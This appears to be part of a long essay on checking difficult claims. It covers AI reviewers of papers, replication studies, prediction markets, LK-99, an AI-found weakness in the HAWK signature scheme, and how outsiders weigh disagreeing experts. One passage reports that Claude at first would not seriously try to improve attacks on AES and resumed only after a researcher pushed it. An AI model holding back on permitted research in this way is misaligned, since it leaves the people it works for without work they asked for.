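Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each one is, but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the mistake is won't know which estimate to challenge.

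Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding an error. Under the proposal's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

The main assumption is that the argument is "stable", meaning that slightly different estimates would not change the conclusion much. As the calculation shows, an argument that needs all 1,000 steps is not stable, so an honest prover could lose even with a correct proof. Most long mathematical proofs are like this. Prover-estimator debate seems better suited to claims that rest on several partly separate lines of evidence. The 2025 paper is theoretical, so it is not yet clear how well the method works with real models and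 human judges.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model that reviews a paper acts as a critic in a debate where the author may not be there to answer. Researchers measure how many real errors it finds and how many of its objections are false alarms. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

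Sarina Xi and colleagues used AI to insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims, and tested models on 713 examples (*FLAWS*, 2025). The best model, GPT-5, included the right passage 39.1% of the time when it could name up to ten suspect passages. The best system in Litvak's 2026 test found 71 of 100 planted errors, and human referees in the BMJ trials found roughly 30%. These tests used different papers and different kinds of error, so the rising scores are weaker evidence of progress than they seem, although current models are certainly much stronger than o3.

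The rate of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as one. Federico Bianchi and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers and asked experts to review 316 of the mistakes it reported (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). The experts confirmed 263 (83.2%), most of them fairly minor, such as a wrong formula that did not affect the conclusions. Son's benchmark gave a model credit only for errors on its list, so it may have counted some genuine mistakes as false alarms. The 6% from Son's benchmark is still more relevant than the 83% to a reader who wants to know whether the main result fails, while the 83% is useful to an author who wants a clean manuscript.

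Google ran a field trial before the 2026 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Authors could have its Gemini model check their papers before the deadline, and did so for more than 80% of submissions. In a survey afterwards, 97% of respondents called the feedback helpful. One author reported that the model had found a simple mistake that invalidated the whole proof and that the authors had missed for months. The trial can't show what share of errors the model catches, because nobody knew how many the papers contained. Authors who found the tool useless may also have been less likely to answer the survey.

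### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI models also helped people find problems in a proof written by a human. Alessandro Masullo had worked for about 12 years on *The Music of the Primes*, a 940-page draft meant to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He began it as a student of Brian Conrad at Stanford. Ravi Vakil, also of Stanford and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on his teaching blog a few hours after Alpöge's announcement.

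Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote of Masullo's proof that Conrad had been "looking closely at it for months" and had given extensive feedback, and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing and show it to enough people before announcing anything. Vakil stressed that the work was "all human, with no AI", and hoped that people would quickly check it and fill any small gaps. Another mathematician, who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026), contrasted the two proofs that day and wrote that Masullo's had been under review and "has been holding up".

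Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems to him, "identified with the assistance of different AI models". According to IANS (2026), he said the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

Masullo's strategy starts from a formula by André Weil with the primes on one side and the zeros on the other. In 1998 Alain Connes found a related formula that works for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo wanted to extend it to all primes, in a setting where only zeros close to the line with real part 1/2 could contribute, and then conclude that there are no others. Some of the problems are easy to see. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that the section meant to put the primes together, on page 514, has a title and a footnote reading "Include section." Chapter 13, which should derive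 the hypothesis, is two pages long. The text of one theorem there is "Let *F* be a number field", with a footnoted reminder to add the correct statement. Chapter 14 then relies on a theorem that the draft never states.

A reader on the forum LessWrong who went through the draft with AI tools thought the first six chapters, over 300 pages, were mostly complete and might be a real contribution. But the draft lacked the step from some primes to all primes, which alone is nearly equivalent to the hypothesis.

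Other objections concern what Masullo did write. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) cites a summary by the mathematician John Baez, which lists an important calculation that may be wrong and an inference that does not follow. Masullo replied that the paper was not ready to submit or circulate, and that he had known of many errors and had expected to spend about a year correcting them. He maintains that the mathematics is finished and only the writing is incomplete. Conrad said a major revision was under way.

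Comparing Conrad's months with the AI-assisted readers' eight hours is a poor test of expert against AI, because he and the readers were answering different questions. Conrad was helping an author develop an argument and judging whether its ideas could work, and he almost certainly noticed the two-page chapter without a main theorem. The readers were checking whether the posted document proved its claim, and one missing step was enough to show that it did not. That is also why specialists could refute Deolalikar's paper in under two weeks without AI. Eight hours is still impressively fast, since most specialists would need far longer to read 940 pages of new number theory.

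The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage received several of the AI reports and discounted them at first sight because ChatGPT "often makes serious objections to easily fixable errors" (Persiflage, 2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*). He still doubted the proof, based on something like a base rate. Around 2017 he had heard rumours that Masullo was claiming this result and several other famous ones, though he had never met Masullo and warned readers not to give the rumours much weight.

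Some invented figures illustrate his complaint about false alarms. Suppose an AI reviewer reports a serious error in 95% of drafts that have one and in 60% of drafts that don't. Its objection then has a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6, so a reader who started at even odds ends up only about 61% confident that the draft has a serious error. If the reviewer reports no serious error, the ratio is 40/5, or 8, in favour of the draft, and the same reader ends up about 89% confident that it is sound. At these rates, a report of no serious error is stronger evidence than an objection.

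But a reader does not have to take the complaint on trust. The AI reviewer names a page, and someone who understands the subject can check that page without reading the other 939. Debate was designed to exploit this advantage. Anyone can confirm that the section on page 514 is missing. A specialist has to check the doubtful calculation, but that would probably take hours instead of months. The check may also show that Masullo can repair the step, in which case the AI model has found a gap but not a reason to give up on the approach.

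### Exact claims and shared blind spots

None of the exact tests could have helped with Masullo's draft. Freivalds' test needs three specific matrices, and a probabilistically checkable proof needs a formal statement and a complete formal proof. Chapter 13 did not yet contain a statement to test. Even a finished paper in ordinary language would not be exact enough. Someone would have to translate it into code and could change its meaning, as happened with the Lean proofs that differed from their papers. If so, a random test would give near certainty about a different claim from the paper's.

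AI reviewers can read an unfinished draft in ordinary language, but no theorem limits how often they miss an error. Asking several of them helps only if they make different mistakes. Repeated rounds of Freivalds' check can reduce the chance of missing an error to one in a million because each round uses fresh random numbers, whereas a second run of the same model may miss the same error as the first. In a record Anthropic released of a Claude agent working on a mathematical problem, the "referees" were other Claude agents from the same session. Such a referee can catch slips, but its approval is much weaker evidence than an outside reviewer's.

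Models from different companies are probably more independent, so it matters that Masullo's readers had used several. But the models still share a good deal of training data. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Litvak's systems also all missed the same seven planted errors.

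## How are complex claims checked when no proof is possible?

No finite series of steps can settle an experimental, statistical or engineering claim for good, as a correct proof settles a theorem. A trial on 1,000 patients supports a conclusion about millions of other people, and an engineer who says nobody can break into a system is making a claim about every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. More evidence can make such claims very probable, but a later study or attack may still overturn them.

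Checkers may also lack access to the evidence. The reader of an experimental paper sees only a summary of the data, the instrument may be the only one of its kind, and a company may keep its code secret. In September 2011, after months of looking for a mistake, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The following year they found a badly connected optical fibre in their timing system. Nobody could have discovered this by reading the paper or reanalysing the data, because the recorded times were wrong. A separate detector in the same laboratory, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from CERN and found that they travelled no faster than light.

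### Running the same analysis again

Researchers can repeat a study in three ways. In a *reproduction*, they run the same analysis on the same data, which exposes mistakes in the code or the reporting. In a *reanalysis*, they ask the same question of the same data but choose their own methods. In a *replication*, they test the claim on new data, which can also show that the first result was a fluke.

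SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried all three on published work in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the final results. The programme's 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018.

Rerunning a paper's analysis requires its data, which are often unavailable. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers. They found shared data for 144 (24%) and could obtain the source data for another 38, which left 418 papers they could not try to reproduce. They tested 143 of the 182 papers with data. About 54% of those tested gave exactly the published numbers, and 74% gave them at least approximately,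 with effects within 15% of the originals.

When authors had shared both data and code, the team could at least approximately reproduce 91% of papers, compared with 38% when it had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many of the failures in the second group may reflect a vague description of the method rather than a wrong result. Data sharing also varies by field. In the accepted version of their paper, Miske and colleagues report that data were available for 54% of papers in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

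A successful reproduction is weak evidence for a claim, since it shows only that the published numbers follow from the data and the chosen method. A failed one is more informative, because reproduction is the least demanding check for a quantitative paper.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues showed how much a result can depend on the chosen method by giving one dataset to 29 teams of analysts (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 2018). The teams had to determine whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish men's leagues, and all the referees they had played under in their careers.

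The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant increase in the odds for dark-skinned players, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

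The teams had made different but defensible decisions, such as whether to adjust for a player's position or league, and used 21 different combinations of these adjustments. They had commented on each other's plans before settling their final analyses, so the spread in their results was not simply due to careless mistakes a colleague would have caught. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained it well.

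A reader of only one of the 29 reports would have seen no sign of this. A published margin of error normally covers chance variation in the data, but not the possibility that an equally competent analyst would have made different choices.

Silberzahn's question might have been unusually open to interpretation. SCORE's reanalysis project instead took a random sample of 100 studies and had at least five analysts test one claim from each. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026) reports 504 reanalyses by 457 people. Only 34% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of effect size, and 57% were within 0.20. The analysts agreed much more about the conclusion: 74% of the reanalyses supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

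So a single analysis is a much better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. The original estimates were also larger, averaging 0.73 against 0.49 for the reanalyses. The original authors may have preferred analyses that gave strong results, or the reanalysts may have leaned towards weak ones, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies. If each analyst had an independent 74% chance of supporting any claim, five analysts would all have done so only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), so the disagreement was somewhat concentrated in particular studies. Nearly half of the experimental studies had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of the observational studies, where analysts have more to adjust for.

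Choosing a more expert analyst would probably not remove the spread. Self-rated expertise made no visible difference to how often a reanalysis matched the original, but most analysts rated themselves highly, so there were few novices for comparison. Analyses that other reviewers rated high in quality agreed with the original conclusions slightly less often than those rated medium.

### Repeating the study

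Replication is the most demanding of the three checks. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. The usual standard for success is a statistically significant result with the original pattern, and 49% of the papers met it. About 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect with a different pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

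Some of this decline would have occurred even if the original researchers had done nothing wrong. Journals mostly publish positive results, and SCORE replicated only those. A study is more likely to reach statistical significance if chance has inflated its effect, and chance usually won't inflate the effect as much in a second study.

The 49% also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original result with the new one, so the original evidence was partly used to confirm itself. Under one of the strictest measures, a replication succeeded only if the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, so an effect that was real but smaller than first reported could fail.

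No replication is exact. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered to the claim. When a replication fails, the original researchers can often argue that the new team changed something essential, and sometimes they are right.

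A good replication is far stronger evidence than a favourable referee's report. Suppose a replication would succeed 90% of the time if the effect is real, and 2.5% of the time by chance if there is no effect. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 90/2.5, or 36, which raises the probability that the effect is real from 50% to about 97%. Failure has a ratio of 10/97.5, or about 0.1, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%.

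These invented figures assume that the replication doesn't repeat a mistake in the original design. If a questionnaire measures politeness when the researchers think it measures honesty, a hundred laboratories can replicate the result and all misinterpret it. Passing one kind of check is also a poor guide to whether a claim will pass another. According to the Center for Open Science, the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to each other.

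### Betting on replications

Replications are expensive, so researchers have tried to predict which studies will replicate. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the price settles at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of replication at about 70%. Anyone who thinks the chance is 90% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

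Anna Dreber, Thomas Pfeiffer and colleagues ran prediction markets on studies that a large project was about to replicate (*Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, 2015). Market prices correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate for 71% of the 41 psychology findings with a completed replication. A survey of the same traders beforehand was right for 58%. The traders were too optimistic overall. Their average price of 55 cents implied a 55% chance of replication, but only 39% of the findings replicated.

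Colin Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) then replicated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large as the originals on average. Thirteen replicated, or 62%, and the average prediction market price had been 63 cents. The market correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes. Such close agreement was partly luck, and when Michael Gordon, Domenico Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects with 103 findings, markets predicted about 73% of outcomes correctly and surveys about 66%.

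The human forecasts in SCORE were similarly good. One group discussed each claim in a structured way and was right 76% of the time, and another traded in a market and was right 78% of the time. These figures use whichever scoring method gave the best result, so they slightly overstate the forecasters' accuracy. If forecasters are right 77% of the time whether or not a finding will replicate, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of 77/23, or about 3.3. That is much weaker evidence than a replication, but much cheaper to get. Three automated systems did not forecast consistently well, but they came from a programme that began in 2019, so we may not be able to infer much about current AI models from their failure.

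A market works only if everyone agrees beforehand how to settle the bet. In the replication markets, the organisers chose the test, said who would carry it out and paid traders according to the result. The 13 measures of success suggest that the choice of rule could be somewhat arbitrary, but the market could still work because traders knew which rule applied. They were betting on the outcome of a particular test, which is not quite the same as betting on whether the claim is true.

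A disputed proof may offer no such test. If people bet on whether Mochizuki has proved the abc conjecture, the two sides would disagree about who had won, since his supporters would cite the journal that published the proof and his critics would cite the unexplained step. Traders could bet instead on whether a proof assistant will accept a given proof by a certain date. But the price would fall if traders expected nobody to prepare the proof for the software, as well as if they doubted the proof.

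### LK-99

Some replications are so cheap that nobody needs to forecast their results. On 22 July 2023, a group of South Korean researchers posted two papers about LK-99, a grey-black material made of lead, oxygen, phosphorus and a little copper. They claimed that it was a superconductor, meaning that it carries electricity with no resistance, at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C. Every known superconductor needs either cold or enormous pressure. Their evidence was a sudden drop in resistance near 104 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

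The ingredients were common and the recipe needed only a furnace and a few days, so laboratories and amateurs around the world started making the material. The first reports conflicted. Some groups found no superconductivity, while others posted videos of their own half-floating flakes. One team reported zero resistance, but only below about −163 °C. Theorists published calculations that many people online took as support, but the calculations showed at most that the material had some features associated with superconductors.

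The failed attempts could not settle the matter by themselves, because the Korean team could say that the other samples were badly made. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the "experimenter's regress". To judge whether a new experiment was done properly, people want to check whether it gave the right result, but the right result is what is in dispute.

Researchers escaped the regress by explaining what the Korean team had seen. Dan Garisto's report in *Nature*, *LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023), describes how the chemist Prashant Jain recognised the temperature at which the resistance dropped. The recipe also produces an impurity, copper sulphide, which changes its structure at about 104 °C. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences measured the impurity and found a similar drop in resistance. Other experiments showed that ordinary magnetism could make a flake stand up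 on one edge. In mid-August a group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart made pure crystals of LK-99, without the sulphur, and found that the crystals were insulators with a resistance of millions of ohms.

The LK-99 episode took less than four weeks. The claim was about as easy to check as a physical claim can be, and a successful replication would have made a researcher famous. Few researchers have such a strong reason to repeat an ordinary psychology experiment, and hardly anyone could have repeated the OPERA experiment.

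### HAWK and the value of surviving scrutiny

The evidence for a security claim is usually that experts tried to break the system and failed. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They could not prove that no fast attack exists, since such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers instead relate a scheme's security to a mathematical problem that they believe is hard, and then wait to see whether anyone can solve it.

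The US standards agency NIST was considering the cryptographic scheme HAWK as a future standard. On 14 May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round after 18 months of evaluation. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

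For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security but spoiled HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that HAWK stopped being a candidate on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

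How much should two years of review have reassured anyone? If reviewers would find a serious weakness with probability *q* when there is one, and never report one that isn't there, their silence has a likelihood ratio of

1/(1 − *q*).

The ratio is 2 when *q* is 50% and 10 when *q* is 90%. *q* is hard to estimate from the number of years alone, because it depends on how many capable people tried, how hard they tried and what tools they had. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that too few people have analysed even the older problems in public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He also thought the new result needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

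Experts had already found some problems with HAWK. *HAWK* (2025), a paper on possible attacks, describes how researchers broke one of the scheme's original assumptions in 2024 and the designers amended it for the second round. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, recalls "three or four" earlier attacks that came very close. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thought only a modest step had been missing. The AI model reached its results first, and a human reached similar ones later the same week.

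NIST had identified the source of the risk. According to a reply to its May announcement, NIST wrote in its report that a main challenge for HAWK would be "a more complete understanding" of its "relatively novel security assumptions". An outsider who had asked about near misses and new assumptions, as well as whether anyone had broken the scheme, would have been much less surprised in July.

The base rate supported the same conclusion. Fifteen schemes reached the third round of NIST's previous competition for quantum-resistant cryptography, and researchers later found serious attacks on at least three of them: GeMSS, Rainbow and SIKE. Anthropic notes that the attack on SIKE took only an hour on a laptop. Reaching the third round was far from a guarantee of security, since at least one in five schemes that did so later failed.

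Confirming that HAWK was weak took far less effort than two years of review. The attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the key. In the same project, Claude also improved the best known attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, but this result was much harder to check because the attack needs far too much computation to run. Claude found the method in a week, and two researchers at Anthropic then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

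AES also shows how surviving scrutiny can discourage further scrutiny. At first Claude would not seriously try to improve on the existing attacks, and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. After a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas, it eventually made the attack on the reduced version 200 to 800 times faster, though the full cipher remains unbroken.

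## How can an outsider choose between disagreeing experts?

Anyone with a computer could confirm that HAWK was weak, but outsiders rarely get such a clear answer while experts are still arguing. Someone who wants to rely on a disputed proof usually has to decide which of its readers to believe, without being able to judge their arguments.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this problem its standard form. An outsider hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that is good enough to use in judging them. Goldman thought the outsider might still have five kinds of evidence:

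- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", who can judge how expert someone is, including through degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

All five are harder to use in a very small field. Suppose only ten people in the world can judge a certain proof, and seven accept it and three reject it.

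### Ten specialists

Most of what specialists say about a proof is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning an outsider can't tell whether it is true. But an outsider may be able to see whether the experts answer each other's objections. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

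If only ten specialists can check a claim, they may not debate it in public. If they do, an outsider can see that someone has replied to an objection, but often can't tell whether the reply answers it. Mochizuki's 41-page reply to Scholze and Stix looked thorough, but it took a number theorist to point out that it missed their main argument.

Meta-experts are just as hard to find, because the people best able to rate each of the ten experts are the other nine, who have already taken sides. Credentials probably won't help an outsider choose either, because all ten are likely to have excellent ones. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. If the whole field teaches a mistake, its best-qualified members will have learned it.

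Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, but a reader should still give less weight to a favourable conclusion when a company funded the study. In a field of ten specialists, almost everyone has some stake in the result. One might be the author's former student, another might have a rival method, and a third might have published theorems that depend on the proof. The most useful verdict may then be one that goes against the speaker's interest, such as a rival's acceptance of the proof or a former student's report of a gap.

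Goldman thought experts' track records might be an outsider's best evidence. Outsiders can check some past answers that they couldn't have judged when the experts gave them, because a question can become easier with time. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Experts who have passed such tests can then vouch for others, including the people they train.

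Specialists in a small field may have judged too few settled cases for their records to be useful. If each of the ten has judged four disputed proofs that have since been settled, someone who is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of getting all four right, and someone who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance. The better judge is therefore only about 2.7 times as likely to have a perfect record.

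Even complete track records can mislead. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Everyone could see how well everyone else had predicted earlier tosses. In one version, the scientists used these records only to rank each other. In another, they also moved their own beliefs towards those of the best predictors. The second group ended up with less accurate beliefs and was worse at recognising its most accurate members, because it settled too early on a few people's opinions. The simulation can't show how often this happens in real science, but it could easily happen in a field where everyone watches the same two leaders.

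### When does a second opinion count?

The remaining evidence is the vote of seven to three. Goldman argues that an outsider should not simply count heads, and he uses likelihood ratios to explain why. Suppose X and Y both accept a claim *H*. The likelihood ratio of their combined verdicts is

When two experts, X and Y, both accept a hypothesis *H*, the strength of their combined support for it is the product of two ratios: [P(X accepts | *H* true) / P(X accepts | *H* false)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, *H* true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, *H* false)]. The first ratio compares how likely X is to accept *H* if it is true with how likely X is to accept it if it is false. The second makes the same comparison for Y, given that X accepts *H*. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when *H* is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

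The first fraction is the evidential weight of X's verdict alone, and the second is the weight that Y's agreement adds. Y's agreement supports the claim only if the second fraction is greater than 1, which means that Y must be more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false.

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees every time, so both probabilities in the second fraction are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. Y could add evidence by reading the proof without seeing X's report, or by starting from X's reasons and looking for objections that X missed.

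Counting only independent verdicts can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose seven of ten specialists accept a proof and three reject it, and that each, reading alone, would reach the right verdict 70% of the time. Each acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and each rejection 3/7. If all ten read the proof independently, three acceptances cancel the three rejections, and the remaining four give a ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, in favour of the proof. But if six of the seven accepted it only because the seventh, their former supervisor, did, there is only one independent acceptance to set against three rejections. The ratio is then (3/7)², or about 0.18, which is more than 5 to 1 against the proof.

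An outsider often won't know who has influenced whom. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may assume two experts are unconnected unless we have evidence that they are connected. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. That seems right, and such a shared influence is very likely in a field of ten people.

### Followers who choose well

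Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to choose, but rejects Goldman's principle that an expert's followers add no further evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with weather forecasts. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but a good deal about which meteorologists are reliable. If so, their choice of this meteorologist is some evidence for the forecast.

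To see how much such a follower could add, suppose half of all specialists are careful and right 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and right 50% of the time. An outsider who can't tell which kind X is should give X's acceptance a ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. Y can't read the proof but knows the specialists, and would follow a careful one 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. If Y follows X, the ratio rises to 41/9, or about 4.6. More followers can only make the outsider surer that X is careful, so the ratio can never go above 90/10, or 9.

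In this example Y meets Goldman's condition. Careful specialists are right more often, so Y is more likely to follow X when the claim is true than when it is false. Coady's objection shows that someone who looks like a blind follower may not be one, but it does not refute the condition.

Coady also thinks Goldman's principle points towards an important phenomenon that economists call an information cascade. Suppose the ten specialists announce their verdicts in turn, and the first two rely on their own readings and accept the proof. The third has found what looks like a gap, but reasons that two favourable readings outweigh one unfavourable reading, and accepts the proof too. Everyone after that is in the same position, so all ten accept without anyone having been lazy or irrational. If each reading is right 70% of the time, this unanimous verdict has a ratio of (7/3)², or about 5, because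 it reflects only two readings. Ten independent acceptances would have a ratio of nearly 4,800.

Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady and denied that we need any principle about dependent opinions. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains Lackey's argument using a logic exam. Beth and Chad give one answer and Anna gives another, but Chad copied from Beth. If Chad first checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, Lackey thinks his agreement counts as some evidence. If he copied without thinking, he was irrational, and we can ignore him for that reason alone.

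Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. In his example, people can tell a chicken's sex by its head movements or by its strut, and each method is right 90% of the time. One person uses the first method and says a chicken is female, while millions of people use the second and say it is male. Nobody can misapply either method, so the millions were bound to agree, and together they deserve no more weight than one of them, even if they never met or copied anyone. Similarly, ten specialists who never speak to each other may all miss the same gap if they learned the same technique.

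Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if an outsider who knew the other opinions could have predicted it with certainty. He admits that some unpredictable opinions also add nothing. For example, Chad might roll a die, reverse Beth's answer if he gets a six, and otherwise copy it. Goldman's condition handles this case more directly, since Chad would agree with Beth five times in six whether she was right or wrong.

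### How much is a majority worth?

When opinions really are independent, a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785 in what is now known as the jury theorem. If eleven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 11, of

C(11, *k*) × 0.7*ᵏ* × 0.3¹¹⁻*ᵏ*,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of eleven. The total is about 92%. With more judges it gets closer and closer to 100%.

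The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further. This could easily happen when a gap is well hidden, because most readers will miss it. All twelve referees of the Kepler proof missed the error in its main estimate.

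Correlation between the judges also limits what a majority can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same ones. Averaging *n* equally good estimates then reduces the error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would. With ρ = 0.3, 20 opinions are worth about 3, and the ten specialists are worth 2.7. No number of opinions can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is about 3.3.

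This formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts, for which a simple model gives similar results. Suppose each of the eleven judges is right 70% of the time. If they always judge independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all share a single verdict 30% of the time, with the same 70% chance of being right, and otherwise judge independently, the majority is right only about 86% of the time. Adding more judges could not raise that above 91%.

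An outsider can't estimate ρ by counting how often experts agree, because good experts agree often anyway. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times in six must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time. Shared mistakes, such as two AI models choosing the same wrong answer, are more informative. It also helps to ask who trained whom, whether the experts used different methods, and whether they wrote down their verdicts before talking to each other.

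### Anderson's checklist

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a checklist for anyone with a high-school education and web access. It starts by ranking people by expertise. The lowest group is laypeople, then people with science degrees, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and those with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the statistics. Above them are scientists trained in the field, those who publish in it, those whose findings other experts build on, and the field's leaders. Anderson gives much more weight to the top three groups.

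Her second test is honesty. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents. The third is "epistemic responsibility", which means answering to other experts. People fail it if they refuse to share their data or methods without good reason, go to the press before making their case to experts, or promote crackpot theories about other subjects. They also fail it if they keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation.

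Anderson illustrates the last point with a person who claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the person repeats the claim. An outsider can see that this is not an answer without knowing any biology. But Anderson accepts that the person would pass this test by replying, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles, because that at least has the form of an answer. In a technical dispute, both sides can usually produce a reply that has this form.

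Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment while the experts are divided, and to accept the consensus once the great majority of trustworthy experts agree, even if a few dissent. She suggests looking for this consensus in literature reviews, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. A field of ten experts is unlikely to have any of these. Her ranking wouldn't settle the abc dispute either, since distinguished mathematicians are on both sides, but suspending judgment there means continuing to treat the conjecture as unproved.

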